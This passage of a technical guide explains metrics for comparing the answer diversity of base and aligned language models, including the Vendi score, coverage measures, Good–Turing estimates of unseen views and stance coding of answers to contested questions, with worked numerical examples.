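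2. Compute the similarity of every pair among the K answers, put the values in a K-by-K matrix, and divide by K.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K, which describe how the answers spread over independent directions. For a valid kernel they are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy: Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is 1 if all answers are identical and K if they are completely dissimilar. In the voting example, the model with two combinations scores 2.0 and the model with four scores 2.8.

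When every pair of 16 answers has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 15s)/16 and the other fifteen are (1 − s)/16. A mean cosine distance of 0.32 means that s is 0.68, which gives one eigenvalue of 0.70 and fifteen of 0.02. The score is then

exp(−0.70 · log 0.70 − 15 · 0.02 · log 0.02) ≈ 4.2.

A mean distance of 0.12 gives one eigenvalue of 0.8875 and fifteen of 0.0075, so the score is about 1.9. In the energy-distance example, the base model would have about 4.2 effective answers and the aligned model about 1.9.

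The Vendi score depends on how many answers the investigator draws. With the same mean distance of 0.32 between answers, the score is 3.4 for 10 answers and 8.0 for 100. Vendi scores from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable, even if everything else matches.

The choice of kernel matters even more. The table covers the two sets of 16 answers, with the distances given above. No two answers are worded identically, and each model's set has eight yes answers and eight no answers.

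| Kernel | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian kernel on the same embeddings (σ = 0.5) | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| 1 if the texts are identical, otherwise 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 if the positions are the same, otherwise 0 | 2 | 2 |

Variety falls by more than half under both embedding kernels but does not change under the other two. A statement such as "the aligned model gives two effective answers" is meaningless unless the kernel is specified.

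The score also depends on the type of entropy used. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family in which higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalues. The order-2 version is 1 / Σ λᵢ², which for cosine similarity gives 2.0 and 1.3 instead of 4.2 and 1.9. This version is the inverse of the collision probability when the kernel only checks whether two answers fall in the same category. The standard version is a reasonable default if the study names it.

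### Logical relations

A natural-language-inference (NLI) classifier predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A simple diversity score counts each contradiction as 1, each neutral pair as 0 and each entailment as −1, then averages over all ordered pairs of answers. This seems well suited to contested questions, because "voting should be compulsory" and "voting should not be compulsory" share nearly all their words but contradict each other.

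Longer answers can also raise this score. If 16 one-sentence answers split evenly between yes and no, 128 of the 240 ordered pairs are contradictions and 112 are entailments, so the score is 0.07. If all 16 say yes, it is −1. Now suppose each answer also gives its own reasons. Two answers that agree no longer entail each other, because each contains claims that the other lacks, and a perfect classifier would label them neutral. The scores rise to 0.53 for the split answers and 0 for the answers that all say yes, although no position has changed. An aligned model that writes longer answers could score as more varied for this reason alone.

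NLI scores therefore work best on short answers or on one sentence that states each answer's conclusion. They also differ from scores that only approximate them. For example, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained a small model to predict NLI labels from sentence embeddings, using labels based on the first 200 tokens of each answer. Such a model can detect a contradiction only if the embeddings encode it.

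### Counting kinds of answer

Another approach is to sort the answers into groups and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as equivalent.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 percent of the other 100. Their program counts the kinds among ten answers by taking them in order and comparing each one with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The grouping can depend on the order, so it's worth repeating the procedure with the answers shuffled.

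An error rate of about one in five could distort the count badly. If the errors were random, ten equivalent answers would be counted as about 2.0 kinds on average, and ten entirely different answers as about 5.5. Published averages range from below 2 to above 8, so the classifier evidently does better on clear cases than on the labelled pairs. Differences between mid-range scores are harder to trust.

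Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from each of twenty aligned models at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different kinds of answer per prompt, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers. For example, Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 kinds in its 2-billion-parameter version and 3.03 in its 27-billion-parameter version. The study included no base models, so it could not measure what alignment changed.

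In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with its aligned version on open-ended prompts from real ChatGPT users. Ten answers from Llama 3 8B included 8.13 different kinds on average, compared with 2.58 for its instruction-tuned version. But a reward model scored the base model's answers only 1.28 for quality, compared with 7.62 for the aligned model's, so many of the extra kinds may have been answers that no user would want.

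To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also compute a utility score:

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − p^k)] · Σ p^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience p, set to 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most kinds of answer of any model tested (6.74), but its utility was 2.81, below the 4.63 of Gemma 2 2B. On contested questions, though, utility could be lower for a model that takes sides, because a reward model trained on human preferences may score balanced answers higher.

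A plain count ignores how common each kind is. If nine of ten answers are of one kind and the tenth is of another, the count is 2, just as it would be for an even split. Semantic entropy uses the shares instead:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. The groups usually consist of answers that entail each other in both directions. The exponential of H is an effective number of kinds, which is 1.4 for the nine-to-one split and 2.0 for the even one. It equals the Vendi score with a kernel of 1 for answers in the same group and 0 for all others. With ten answers it can never exceed 10, and it tends to be too low when a model has many rare kinds of answer.

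Answers can also be grouped by a single attribute. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had pairs of base and instruction-tuned models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", labelled attributes such as the location, and computed the entropy of each attribute separately. The tuned models' stories varied much less than those of their base models under every prompting method tested. For a contested question, the same approach could measure the variety of positions separately from the variety of arguments or examples. Zhang and colleagues' rule for equivalence would mix these together.

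### An early comparison and its limits

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and aligned (chat) versions of Llama 2 7B. Each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times at temperature 1, with up to 128 tokens per continuation. The mean similarity between pairs of continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the aligned model. A plot of the continuations' embeddings showed four separate clusters for the aligned model and a wide scatter for the base model.

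The two averages come from TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in each text and give more weight to rare ones, so they measure shared vocabulary. Two continuations with the same facts in different words would score low. The averages are sometimes mistaken for embedding similarities because the paper presents them as evidence about meaning.

With 200 continuations per model, the difference is well established for this prompt. But one prompt is very little evidence about prompts in general, and a biographical fact leaves no room for differences of opinion. The chat model was also given raw text to continue, without its chat template. Mohammadi attributes the narrowing to RLHF, but the comparison can't separate RLHF from the supervised fine-tuning that came before it.

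The paper's other main test is closer to an open-ended task. Each model invented 100 customers and their reviews of a coffee machine. The base model's customers covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, while the aligned model's covered six and were all between 28 and 35 years old. Variety and fairness are separate questions, though, because about 80 percent of the base model's more varied customers were still men. Nearly all of the aligned model's were women.

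### Per prompt and across prompts

An investigator can apply any of these formulas per prompt or across prompts. If Kirk and colleagues had drawn only one answer per prompt in their 2023 study, they would have missed most of the narrowing after RLHF. Later papers often cite the study for broader claims than its design supports. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) correctly describes it as a comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence that variety falls relative to the base model.

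Shaib and colleagues had one summary of each article from each model, so they measured diversity across prompts. This helps explain why their Self-BLEU scores were close to zero, since summaries of different news stories share few long phrases, unlike answers to the same question. Their results are therefore more useful for detecting templates across a model's whole output than for measuring how much its answers to a single question vary.

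### Equal variety with no shared view

Suppose a base model answers yes to compulsory voting half the time and no half the time. Its aligned version presents both sides half the time and declines to answer the other half. Each model gives two kinds of answer equally often, so they have the same count, semantic entropy and Vendi score by position. But the models never give the same kind of answer, so the total variation distance between their answer distributions is 1.

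A diversity metric never compares one model's answers with the other's. We therefore can't tell which answers disappeared when the score drops from 4.2 effective answers to 1.9, or whether any survived when it stays the same. A better kernel or classifier can't fix this. Friedman and Dieng present the lack of comparison as an advantage, because the Vendi score works where no reference set exists.

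### A small set of metrics

Many diversity metrics measure largely the same thing. Shaib and colleagues found that the compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most of the other lexical scores, so it can stand in for them. They recommend adding Self-BLEU, self-repetition, and the compression ratio of the sequence of parts of speech, which detects repeated sentence patterns. For each text, self-repetition counts how many other texts contain each of its four-word phrases, adds up the counts, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The final score is the average over all texts.

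The argument for Self-BLEU is weaker than it looks. Seven of the nine text sources scored 0.003 or less on the first dataset, and a metric that hardly varies will often correlate weakly with other metrics. The researchers rejected a similarity score based on BERT embeddings partly because it also barely varied between sources. Self-BLEU may be more informative on answers to the same prompt, but investigators should check that it varies before including it.

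*Forty Shades of Blue* provides a similar check for embedding metrics. It reports the average embedding distance, the Vendi score and the imitation NLI score for thirteen combinations of model and method on one set of open-ended prompts. The distance and the Vendi score ranked all thirteen in the same order, so reporting both adds little. The NLI score ranked them differently. For example, a model trained with the diversity method DivPO was more varied than one trained with a rival method, DARLING, by embedding distance (0.274 against 0.203) but less varied by the NLI score (0.410 against 0.430). All of these models had gone through post-training, including the Qwen3 8B model that the paper calls its base, so the scores don't compare a pretrained model with an aligned one.

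For a base and an aligned model, four metrics cover most of what the larger sets measure:

| Metric | Answers to use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | All answers to one prompt, cut to equal length | Repeated wording |
| Self-repetition | One answer to each prompt, cut to equal length | Templates that recur across topics |
| Average cosine distance | All answers to one prompt | Overall similarity of content and tone |
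| Exponential of semantic entropy | All answers to one prompt | Effective number of kinds of answer |

The choice of the last two goes beyond Shaib and colleagues' evidence, which was almost entirely about wording and included no base models. Low correlation also doesn't show that a metric is good, since random numbers would have low correlation too, so agreement with human raters needs a separate test. The comparison requires the same number of answers per prompt from both models.

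Averaging the four metrics into a single diversity score would hide conflicts between them, such as the split between lexical and semantic metrics in Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 study. Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they generated each answer by switching at random between a base and an aligned model. Lexical diversity looked competitive with their best methods, but random switching never gave the best trade-off between quality and semantic entropy.

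## Measuring which of the base model's answers the aligned model still gives

Unlike diversity metrics, coverage compares the two models' answers with each other, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the base model's answers that belong to a kind the aligned model also gives, so a low value means that some kinds of answer have gone missing. Precision is the share of the aligned model's answers that belong to a kind the base model also gives, and it is low when new kinds have appeared.

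In the voting example, recall is 0.36 for version A and 0.30 for version B, and precision is 1 for both. A plain count shows one of the four kinds surviving in each case. The count is more useful for tracking minority views, because recall drops by only 0.04 when a kind with a 4 percent share disappears.

Both measures, taken literally, would be 1 for almost any pair of models, because a language model sampled without a cutoff gives every text a nonzero probability. Coverage therefore always depends on a threshold or sample size.

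Recall also depends on the reference answers it is measured against. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measured coverage against lists of valid answers. When models were repeatedly asked to write about a famous physicist, they named only about 6 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list. Contested questions have no such list, so the reference has to be the base model's answers, including any off-topic text. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 base answers were off-topic and 60 of 100 aligned answers were refusals, which gives a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.40. If the off-topic text is removed from the reference, recall rises to 1, because the aligned model still gives both "yes" and "no".

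### Nearest neighbours instead of categories

Precision and recall can also be computed from embeddings, without sorting the answers into kinds. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, adapted a method from image generation:

1. Embed the reference texts and the model's texts, then compress the vectors to remove noise.
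2. Around each reference text, draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts. Together these balls stand for the range of the reference.
3. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the model's texts in the same way. Recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside at least one of them.

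They set k to 4. They used 4,000 texts per set because the values levelled off only at about 3,000. Their vectors came from GPT-2 Large, as in MAUVE, so their results probably have the same bias toward the end of a text.

Precision and recall show whether a set of texts lacks variety or includes material outside the reference, a difference that a single score can hide. With world and sports news as the reference, MAUVE gave almost the same score to a set with only world news and a set that also included business and technology, but the two sets differed in precision and recall.

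In the main experiment, base and tuned models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, continued the first ten words of human-written web pages. The tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. MAUVE again showed no clear difference. In a second task, writing short biographies, the tuned models' recall rose substantially when the prompt contained more examples, but stayed below the base models'.

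Precision measures how closely a model's outputs match the reference texts, not how good they are. With one example in the prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct kept writing about Marie Curie and Albert Einstein. Its recall was low, as expected, but its precision was also low because the reference biographies included few scientists.

These results are an early sign of narrowing, but they don't show which of the base model's answers the tuned model still gives, because the reference was human text. A tuned model could cover less of that text than its base model does and still cover parts that the base model misses. The method can also compare two models directly, but Le Bronnec and colleagues did this only between chat models, for creative writing. With Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Nearly all of Mistral's output lay within Llama's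 range, but it didn't cover the whole range. Using Mistral as the reference swaps the two numbers, apart from sampling error, giving a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.98.

Nearest-neighbour balls become unreliable with only ten answers per prompt. Suppose an aligned model gives nine "yes" answers and one refusal. The refusal's only neighbours are the distant "yes" answers, so its ball extends to them whatever the value of k. Any "no" from the base model that falls inside that ball counts as surviving, although the aligned model never answered "no". A later variant from image generation draws balls only around the reference texts, here the base model's answers, and checks whether each contains at least one of the aligned model's answers. This removes that particular problem, but with so few answers per prompt, sorting them into kinds is still safer.

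### Fidelity and diversity from transport costs

Recall based on kinds has another weakness, which is that it ignores how often each kind occurs. If "no" falls from half of the answers to one in ten, recall stays at 1. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, proposed a pair of metrics in July 2026 that do respond to such shifts. With the base model's answers as the reference, the calculation goes as follows:

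1. Embed both sets. If the vectors form clear clusters, replace each set with its cluster centres, weighted by size. Otherwise use the answers themselves.
2. Find the distance from each aligned answer to the nearest base answer, and average. Call this cost c.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance W between the two sets. This is also an average distance, but now every base answer must receive its full share of the aligned answers, so W is never smaller than c.
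4. Compute s, the average distance between two random draws from the base answers, to set the scale.

Then

fidelity = exp(−c / s),

diversity = exp(−(W − c) / s),

fidelity · diversity = exp(−W / s).

Fidelity is high if every aligned answer is close to some base answer. Diversity is high if spreading the aligned answers over the whole base set moves them only slightly farther than sending each one to its nearest base answer. Their product is the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

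The table applies these formulas to a base model that answers yes and no equally often. The distance between "yes" and "no" is 1, and "both sides" is halfway between them. Precision and recall are calculated over these three kinds of answer.

| Aligned answers | Precision | Recall | Fidelity | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half yes, half no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% yes, 10% no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
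| All yes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All both sides | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |

The diversity score in the last row is easy to misread in studies of contested questions. A model that gives the same balanced answer every time gets a perfect score. That answer is equally far from "yes" and "no", so its distance from the nearest base answer already equals the full transport cost, and the whole change shows up as low fidelity. A high diversity score means only that the aligned answers don't favour one part of the base model's range, not that they differ from each other.

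Wang, Manole and colleagues tested the metrics on texts with known topics. They built ten collections, five from academic papers and five from Wikipedia, each with ten randomly chosen categories. They used half of the texts in each category as the reference and made ten nested sets from the other half, with one category, then two, and so on up to all ten. As categories are added, diversity should rise and fidelity should stay level.

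Diversity rose by 0.013 to 0.025 per added category in all ten collections, while fidelity had no significant trend in eight. In a separate check, the researchers replaced the reference categories one at a time with unrelated ones, and fidelity fell by about 0.01 per replacement. Nearest-neighbour precision and recall gave similar results on the five Wikipedia collections, so the new metrics' practical advantage is still unproven.

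The experiment did not test contested questions or compare base models with aligned ones. Texts on number theory and art differ in nearly every content word, whereas arguments for and against compulsory voting share most of their vocabulary. The metrics' success with topics is therefore weak evidence that they would detect when an aligned model no longer takes a position that the base model took.

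Small samples distort both metrics, as they do Wasserstein distance, so both need a noise floor. For two batches of ten answers from the earlier base model, which gives ten kinds of answer equally often, fidelity is about two thirds and diversity about 0.8, although the true values are both 1.

### How many samples a rare view needs

If a model gives a view with probability p, the view is missing from n independent answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5 percent, a study with 16 answers per prompt has a 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent, chance of missing the view. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once takes 59 answers, or 299 when p is 1 percent.

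The same formula works in reverse. If a view never appears, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is the value of p at which n answers would miss it only 5 percent of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Answers | Chance of missing a 5% view | Chance of missing a 1% view | Upper limit on the rate after zero sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 16 | 44% | 85% | 17% |
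| 50 | 8% | 61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | Under 0.001% | 4.9% | 1.0% |

Zero sightings in 16 answers are thus compatible with a model that gives the view one time in six.

A view that appears in the base model's sample but not in the aligned model's also does not establish a loss. Suppose a view appears in two of 16 base model answers and none of 16 aligned model answers. If both models gave the view equally often, both occurrences would come from the base model 24 percent of the time. This probability drops below 5 percent only when the view appears in at least five of the base model's answers and none of the aligned model's.

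Combining prompts helps if the same position is possible on all of them. Suppose an aligned model answers each of 200 questions 10 times and never gives an outright "no". Together, the 2,000 answers put an upper limit of 0.15 percent on its average rate of "no" over those questions, but the limit for any single question is still 26 percent.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

An upper limit applies to a view that the investigator can name, but a sample also misses views that nobody thought to look for. The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of those views. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and largely credited Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts this history and reports that Good later forgot Turing's simple justification.

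The estimated unseen share is the number of singletons (kinds that appear exactly once) divided by the number of answers. Suppose 16 base answers contain one kind seven times, two kinds twice each, and five kinds once each. The estimate is then 5/16, meaning that about 31 percent of further answers would be of a kind not yet seen.

One way to see why this works is to set aside each answer in turn and ask whether its kind occurs among the other 15. It doesn't for exactly the five singletons, so 5/16 is the observed rate at which an answer brings something new. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact identity:

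E[f₁] / n = Σ p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

where f₁ is the number of singletons and the sum runs over all kinds, each with its own probability p. The right-hand side is the expected unseen share after n − 1 answers, so the estimate is slightly too high on average for a sample of n.

The Good–Turing estimate also sets an upper limit on measured recall. Even a second batch of 16 answers from the same base model would have a recall of only about 0.69, because about 31 percent of new base answers would be of a kind absent from that batch. An aligned model with a recall of 0.60 has therefore lost much less than 40 percent of the base model's range, and may have lost none of it.

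With 16 answers the estimate is rough. For a model with ten equally common kinds, the true unseen share averages 19 percent, while the estimate averages 21 percent with a standard deviation of 9 points. There is a general guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites, that with 95 percent confidence the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / n).

At n = 16 the error bound is 1.33, which rules out nothing, since a share can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points takes about 2,600 answers. The bound covers the worst case, so real errors are usually smaller.

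The estimate can also be zero when the true value is not. If all 16 answers are of one kind, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, but all other kinds of answer together could still have a rate of 17 percent.

Grouping errors, by contrast, raise the estimated unseen share. A program that wrongly separates one answer in ten from its group creates 1.6 false singletons per 16 answers, which adds about 10 percentage points to the estimate. If the program treated every difference in wording as a new kind of answer, all 16 answers would be singletons and the estimate would be 100 percent.

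Chao's lower bound, an ecological estimator that *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions alongside Good–Turing, estimates how many kinds are unseen. Its usual form is

(n − 1)/n · f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. In the example this is 15/16 · 25/4, or about 6. With the eight kinds already seen, the model has at least about 14.

### Unseen kinds in language-model answers

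Several recent studies use these estimators on language models. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct semantic entropy, which tends to be too low when estimated from only ten answers. If the frequencies follow a Zipf pattern, with the second kind of answer half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, ten answers miss an average of at least one kind when there are five or more.

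They estimate the total number of kinds by dividing the number seen by the Good–Turing coverage, which is 1 minus the unseen share. If each kind appears only once, the coverage is zero, so they instead use an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail each other. Adjusting entropy with the combined method reduced the error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, though the "true" entropy was itself estimated from 100 answers.

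For the 16 answers above, dividing 8 by 0.69 gives 11.6 kinds, fewer than the 14 from Chao's bound. The division assumes unseen kinds are as common as seen ones, but they are usually rarer, so Chao's bound is the safer choice for counting missing views. McCabe and colleagues worked with tuned models on question-answering datasets, so their results don't establish how well either estimator performs on contested questions.

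Kinds of answer missing from the samples also bias the comparison between a base and an aligned model, even when both samples are the same size. Suppose the base model has 100 equally common kinds of answer and the aligned model has four. With 16 answers from each, we would see about 15 kinds from the base model and about four from the aligned model. The true ratio is 25 to 1, but the observed ratio is less than 4 to 1, so the samples understate how much narrower the aligned model's range of answers is.

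Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, deal with this by equalising coverage instead of sample size. They split 1.7 million responses from 27 models into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that entail each other. For each topic, they then reduced every model's sample to the lowest estimated coverage among the models. Their coverage formula refines Good–Turing by also using the number of kinds that appear twice. For the 16 answers above, it gives an unseen share of 30 percent instead of 31.

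The method suits the study, which had thousands of claims per model and topic, but it would fail with only 16 answers. In the example with 100 kinds, the base sample covers only about 15 percent of the distribution, while a single answer from the aligned model already covers 25 percent. The estimators also assume independent draws, but claims from the same response tend to occur together. All 27 models in the study were tuned, so it doesn't measure what tuning removed.

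*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) offers a more practical method when few samples can be drawn. It uses a relative of the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop, and continues sampling as long as another answer would noticeably reduce the unseen share. In a comparison of base and aligned models, this method would draw more samples for questions with many singletons.

### Reporting a missing view

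When a view appears in none of the aligned model's sampled answers, a report should give an upper limit on the view's rate rather than call it absent. No sample can establish that "the aligned model no longer argues against compulsory voting." An adequate version would be: "An outright 'no' appeared in 5 of 16 base answers (31 percent, 95 percent interval 11 to 59) and in none of 16 aligned answers (upper limit 17 percent)." Giving the upper limit also makes it obvious when the sample was too small for the claim.

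The 17 percent limit is valid for one view chosen in advance. If an investigator lists five views and reports whichever are missing, each limit should use a confidence level of 99 percent, so that the five limits are all correct at least 95 percent of the time. With 16 answers, this raises the limit to 25 percent. The list of views can come from the base model's answers or from people who know the debate, but the investigator should finalize it before reading the aligned model's answers.

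The sample size should depend on the claim. Showing that a view has fallen below 1 percent on a particular question takes 299 answers in which the view never appears, or 473 if it appears once. If collecting that many answers is impractical, the investigator can report an upper limit on the view's average frequency across many questions and state that individual questions may differ.

The report should also give each model's estimated unseen share and the rule for grouping answers, since both affect how many views seem to be missing. The limit holds only for the prompt and sampling settings in the study. In the most extreme case Kirsten and colleagues found, ordinary sampling produced 1 percent as many valid answers as repeatedly asking the model for new ones.

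## Coding answers by the position they take on a contested question

Stance coding uses written rules to classify every answer from both models by the position it takes. The claim that an aligned model no longer answers "no", for example, depends on the rule for what counts as a "no". The codes don't record greetings, length or phrasing, which can change an answer's embedding more than a change of position does. The result is a small table of counts that readers can check against the answers.

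### The procedure

1. Choose the questions and restate each one as a proposition, such as "Cities should ban private cars from their centres", so that "yes" and "no" have fixed meanings.
2. Write the codes, with rules for hard cases, before reading the answers. A pilot batch can help, as long as the investigator leaves it out of the results.
3. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers together, and have people or a language model (the judge) give each answer a code.
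4. Have two people independently code a random subset from each model, and measure how well they agree with each other and with the judge.
5. Count the codes for each question and model, compute the distance between the two stance distributions, and average over questions.

An investigator who writes the codes after seeing the aligned model hedge can define "both sides" broadly enough to make the result look striking. Rules for hard cases matter as much as the list of codes, because without them two coders will treat the same answer differently. For example, an answer may concede that disabled drivers need access but still support the ban, list facts without arguing for anything, or disclaim any opinion and then argue for one side.

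Each question should contain only one claim. In pilot experiments for *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark based on politicians' social media posts, models did not always take a clear stance when responding to a post, particularly when the post made several claims.

Loaded words in a question can also change the position a model takes. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models matched questions that differed only in politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. If a study uses only one side's vocabulary, a difference in how strongly two models react to wording can look like a difference in their views.

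### Binary, ordered and open-ended codes

The simplest scheme has two codes, "yes" and "no". *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reduces the graded survey answers of elected Swiss politicians to these two codes and discards neutral answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses a judge to decide whether a free answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the listed options, and a balanced answer fails this test. Both choices are risky when comparing a base model with an aligned one, because balanced answers may be the main thing post-training adds.

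An ordered scheme also records how strongly an answer favours one side. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-point scale for texts about political issues. "Only pro" and "only con" texts present one side. "Mostly pro" and "mostly con" texts overwhelmingly favour one side but briefly mention the other. The midpoint is for neutral or ambivalent texts, and refusals have a separate code outside the scale.

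"Both sides", "refuses" and "off topic" need separate codes because all three might otherwise end up in the middle of the scale. A balanced answer gives arguments for each side, a refusal gives none, and an off-topic answer does not address the question. Even the midpoint used by Röttger and colleagues can mix balanced arguments with neutral descriptions that contain no arguments. One solution is to record whether each answer argues for the proposition, whether it argues against it, and what it concludes.

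Open-ended schemes suit questions with more than two sides. The investigator extracts views from a set of texts and groups them into codes. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written comments on proposed US regulations, extracted about 78 framings of the argument from roughly a dozen public comments on each proposal, then grouped them into about 25. A judge labelled each pair of a model's framing and a human one as "same", "related", "opposing" or "different", and only "same" counted as a match. In one example, 80 framings were grouped into 13. The same model answer would probably cover a larger share of 13 broad framings than of 25 narrow ones, so coverage scores are comparable only under the same grouping.

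Model judges also tend to split views too finely. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to count the distinct opinions in paragraphs made up of several arguments. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5 percent of the predictions were too high. People also found the task hard, giving the exact number only 44 percent of the time.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, matched views by embedding similarity and found that several generated views often matched the same human view because they repeated words from the question. To address this, they masked those words and accepted a match only if each view was the other's closest counterpart.

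### Twenty answers from each model

In this invented example, a base model and its aligned version each answer "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" twenty times. "Other" covers refusals and off-topic text.

| | Yes | No | Both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Aligned model | 2 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

The total variation distance is

½ · (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.20) = 0.75,

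or fifteen of the twenty answers.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. Let P and Q be the two models' shares, M their average, and H entropy. Then

JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2 = 1.782 − (1.846 + 0.748) / 2 = 0.485 bits.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0, when each code has the same share of both models' answers, to 1 bit, when the models have no codes in common. It is also the average information that an answer's code gives about which model wrote the answer, if each model wrote half the answers.

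The KL divergence of the base model relative to the aligned model is infinite only because no aligned answer falls under "other". In the other direction, it is 2.30 bits.

Entropy falls from 1.85 to 0.75 bits, or from 3.6 to 1.7 effective categories, so the aligned model is much narrower by this measure. But its answers include the arguments on each side more often. The case against a ban appears in only 8 of the 20 base answers (six "no" and two "both") but in 18 of the 20 aligned answers, even though an outright "no" has become rare. The case for a ban rises from 10 answers to 19.

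### Merging and splitting the codes

The same forty answers give very different results under other coding schemes. For the last row, a coder split "both" into answers that lean yes, balanced answers, and answers that lean no. Of the base model's two "both" answers, one leans yes and one leans no. Of the aligned model's seventeen, 12 lean yes, 4 are balanced, and 1 leans no.

| Scheme | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | KL of base relative to aligned (bits) | Effective categories, base to aligned |
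|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, both, other | 0.75 | 0.485 | Infinite | 3.6 to 1.7 |
| "Both" and "other" merged | 0.55 | 0.240 | 1.12 | 3.0 to 1.7 |
| "Other" dropped | 0.73 | 0.425 | 1.91 | 2.6 to 1.7 |
| Only "yes" and "no" kept | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 2.0 to 1.9 |
| Each "both" counted as half a yes and half a no | 0.20 | 0.109 | Infinite | 2.9 to 2.0 |
| "Both" split into three | 0.75 | 0.539 | Infinite | 3.9 to 3.2 |

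Keeping only "yes" and "no" answers makes the change almost disappear, because it discards 17 of the 20 aligned answers. Counting each balanced answer as half a yes and half a no has a similar effect. Dierking and colleagues split answers between perspectives this way when they trained a model toward a target mix of views. The method suits a study of how often each view reaches users, but it treats ten balanced answers the same as five "yes" and five "no" answers.

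Splitting the "both" code raises the aligned model's diversity from 1.7 effective categories to 3.2, not far below the base model's 3.9, because most of the variety in the aligned model's answers was within that code.

Merging codes never increases any of the three distances, so splitting codes never reduces them. Dropping answers can raise or lower the distances because it changes the shares of all the remaining codes. It is safest to choose one main scheme in advance and also report results under one coarser and one finer scheme.

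### What small samples do to these figures

As with the earlier metrics, small samples of stance codes give entropy estimates that are too low and distance estimates that are too high. The table shows the averages we would expect if the base model's true shares were exactly those in the example.

| Answers per batch | Entropy (true value 1.85 bits) | Jensen–Shannon between two base batches (true value 0) | Total variation between two base batches (true value 0) |
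|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

As before, averaging over questions doesn't remove these errors. With five answers, the entropy estimate is too low by an average of 0.51 bits for the base model and 0.27 bits for the aligned model, so the narrowing looks smaller than it is.

A standard correction for sampling bias adds 0.72 · (k − 1) / n bits to the measured entropy, where k is the number of codes that appear and n is the number of answers. For the distances, the investigator should report the noise floor. The investigator could also compute MMD on the codes, which has an estimator without this bias.

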